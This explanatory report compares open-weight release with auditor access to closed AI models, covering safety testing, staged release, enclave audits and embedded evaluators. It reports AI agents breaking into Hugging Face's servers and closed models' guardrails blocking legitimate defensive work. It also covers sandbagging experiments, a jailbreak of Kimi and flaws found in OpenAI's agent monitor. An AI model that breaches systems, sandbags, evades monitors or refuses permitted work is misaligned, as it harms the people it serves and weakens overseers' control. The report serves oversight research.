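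To limit misuse, Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He believes open models may carry a higher risk, but he wants testing to determine this for each model.

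The investor David Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. He says the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and open models. The exemption for less capable models partly answers this charge. But even a neutral rule would affect open developers more than closed ones. If a closed model does badly on a test, its developer can add filters and monitor its customers. A developer of open weights has to change the model or withhold it. Tse and colleagues accept this consequence and recommend that test results trigger action at lower levels of capability for open models.

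It's also unclear whether the tests are good enough to decide the matter. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very hard to infer much from test results about settings that weren't tested. With open weights, the results also have to cover versions that other people will make later. Amodei concedes that the tests would have to be global to work, but he thinks China's government might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it has an interest in doing so.

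The law firm Mishcon de Reya replied to Anthropic independently of both camps. It agrees that rules should depend more on capability and risk than on openness, but wants them limited to enforceable controls. It also points out that professionals rely on open models for sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security tests.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can widen access to a model in steps instead of publishing the weights at once or keeping them secret for good. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) sets out this approach for Thinking Machines Lab, the American company behind the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company considers what a model could do, including without its guardrails, and how well society can defend itself. Defenders need to work with capable models to prepare, but wider access also lets more potential attackers use them. The options include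 a monitored API, fine-tuning on the developer's own machines and access for vetted defenders. At each step, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

The company's own tests of the Inkling models covered dangerous knowledge, misuse of tools, and harmful requests in 17 languages using text, images and sound. Four outside organisations tested the models before release: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous they could become, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

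Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This standard has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss, since the baseline rises with every release. The company acknowledges that matching existing models isn't enough. It also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would help people cause harm, but it still made the final judgement about its own product.

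Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want the whole industry to adopt tiered release. Under their proposal, developers would open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can effectively mitigate its risks. They note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A careful developer acting alone may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability only until a less careful one catches up.

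The positions differ most on who bears the burden of proof. The letter's signatories want evidence of harm before governments restrict open models, while Özcan and colleagues want evidence of safety before a developer releases a powerful one, and warn that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. The case for caution is stronger for models near the frontier, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take back an open model's. But delay puts defenders at a disadvantage if they have to wait for tools that attackers already have.

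### Whether outside inspection makes open models safer

Inspection makes a model safer only if capable people look, their tools reveal the flaw, and someone corrects it. Capable people do look; AISI and Goodfire, for example, have both analysed Kimi models. The tools are less reliable, since sparse autoencoders miss rare concepts and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce false details. The evidence for the third condition is weakest, because it is hard to find cases in which someone had to act on the result.

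| Model | What outsiders did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's R1 1776 | Compared two copies and found that compression had brought back some censorship | Perplexity fixed its service |
| Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 | The security company Mindgard got past its safeguards within a week | Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News reported the case |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | AISI and the American testing centre CAISI measured its cyber abilities | The results informed governments but created no duty for Moonshot |
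| Ai2's Olmo 3 | Researchers showed that paraphrased test questions can inflate apparent progress | Other researchers can check the finding |

Perplexity's case comes closest to what the letter's signatories describe. The researchers could compare the two copies because the weights were public, and the company risked losing customers if it didn't fix its product. But the researchers compared the copies' answers and didn't need to read any activations. Mindgard also used prompts, which it could have tried on a closed model. No outsider in the four cases found a dangerous flaw in an open model's activations and got the developer to fix it. The tools are new, so this may still happen, but for now the safety benefit of reading an open model's internals is mostly potential.

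Anthropic's staff provide a better example of using inspection to find a cause. NLAs helped them trace Claude's replies in the wrong language to faulty training examples. An outsider with only the weights could not have confirmed that cause, and could have fixed only their own copy of the model.

The comparison with open-source software also has limits. A programmer who finds a bug can often identify the faulty line and propose a replacement, but someone who finds a harmful tendency in a model usually has to retrain it and hope the tendency is gone. In both cases, an update helps only those who install it. Tse and colleagues note that the provider of a closed model can correct it for all customers at once, while a flaw in a popular open model can persist in every product built on it.

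### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated, the guardrails on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified its reverse engineering as an attempted attack and blocked the work. Hugging Face then used open-weight models to help with the investigation.

The case supports the claim that defenders benefit from access, because Hugging Face could run a capable model during an emergency without asking a provider to make an exception. The intruders also came from a closed developer, which bears out the signatories' warning that closed systems aren't safe by default.

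Hugging Face used the open models as tools for studying an attack and didn't need to examine their internals, so the case isn't evidence that inspection improves open models. An attacker could use the same models just as freely. Closed providers might also support such investigations by approving investigators in advance, but a company that had never expected an attack might not have approval when it needed it.

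### Opening closed models to auditors

A developer can let selected auditors inspect a model's internals without releasing its weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outside assessments need such access because they mostly rely on inputs and outputs, which can conceal where a model is vulnerable.

Experiments with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, support the argument. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities of models made to sandbag, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task did so consistently. Training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The result supports letting auditors train a model, which a fine-tuning API might allow, but doesn't show that they also need to read activations.

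Developers worry that deeper access could expose their weights to theft. One way to reduce this risk is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. Both sides can check a signed record of the program inside before sending it anything. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced a trial of this approach at Google DeepMind. Two evaluators, the non-profit AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, which describes the trial's software.

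This prevents a developer from training on the test questions, but the evaluators still judged the model by its answers. The think tank Pour Demain has designed a version for tests that use some of a model's internals. Tinfoil (2026), whose enclave service hosts it, explains that the auditor supplies data and code, the developer supplies the weights, and only the results of an agreed computation leave the enclave. This works well for a fixed test, such as running a known probe, but less well for open-ended investigation, because an auditor who finds something odd at one layer may want to run further experiments that nobody had agreed on.

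### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Until then, evaluators had usually worked from outside, under conditions the developer set. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had API access to several versions and to the model's unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report.

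A pilot at OpenAI had already gone further. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could study internal code and speak to some technical staff, always with an escort. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

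The right to publish then became a source of conflict. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

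Ten days later Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or certain details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly whether it considers them justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Others, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do more limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

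OpenAI announced its arrangements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire, which specialises in models' internals, will analyse models during training. Its work is the closest of the four to the white-box analysis that outsiders can do on open weights, but it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

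Critics say this falls short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The AI commentator Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but concludes that they don't have employee-level access.

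Access to staff also depends on whether staff feel able to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

### What each arrangement offers

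| | Open weights | Auditors inside a closed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the analysts | Nobody; anyone with the skills and hardware can start | The developer |
| What they can examine | Weights and activations, but rarely training data | Whatever the agreement allows, sometimes including training data and staff |
| Control over publication | None by the developer | Ranges from limited redactions to prior approval |
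| Breadth of scrutiny | Potentially thousands of groups | Six METR employees at Anthropic; four organisations at OpenAI |
| Misuse risk | Anyone can remove safeguards, and the release is permanent | Mainly theft or leaks; the developer can end access |
| Who can correct a flaw | Each user, for that user's copy | The developer, for all its customers |

Open release is clearly better for independence and breadth. A researcher who suspects that Kimi K3 has hidden behavior can investigate without the developer's permission, though this takes a lot of hardware. Auditors inside a company are less likely to help an attacker and can examine the training process, which the weights alone don't reveal. They also report to people who can fix what they find, but reporting a problem doesn't guarantee a fix, as the unverified patches at OpenAI show.

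Auditor access is also the only one of these options available for the most capable models, because their developers keep them closed. It will be much less useful if developers continue to choose and pay their own examiners. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, although the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued against significant commercial ties of this kind. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal to pool the industry's money under the rule that "auditees can pay but not select". That would remove one of the developer's main sources of influence, but evaluators would still need guaranteed rights to access the models and publish their findings.
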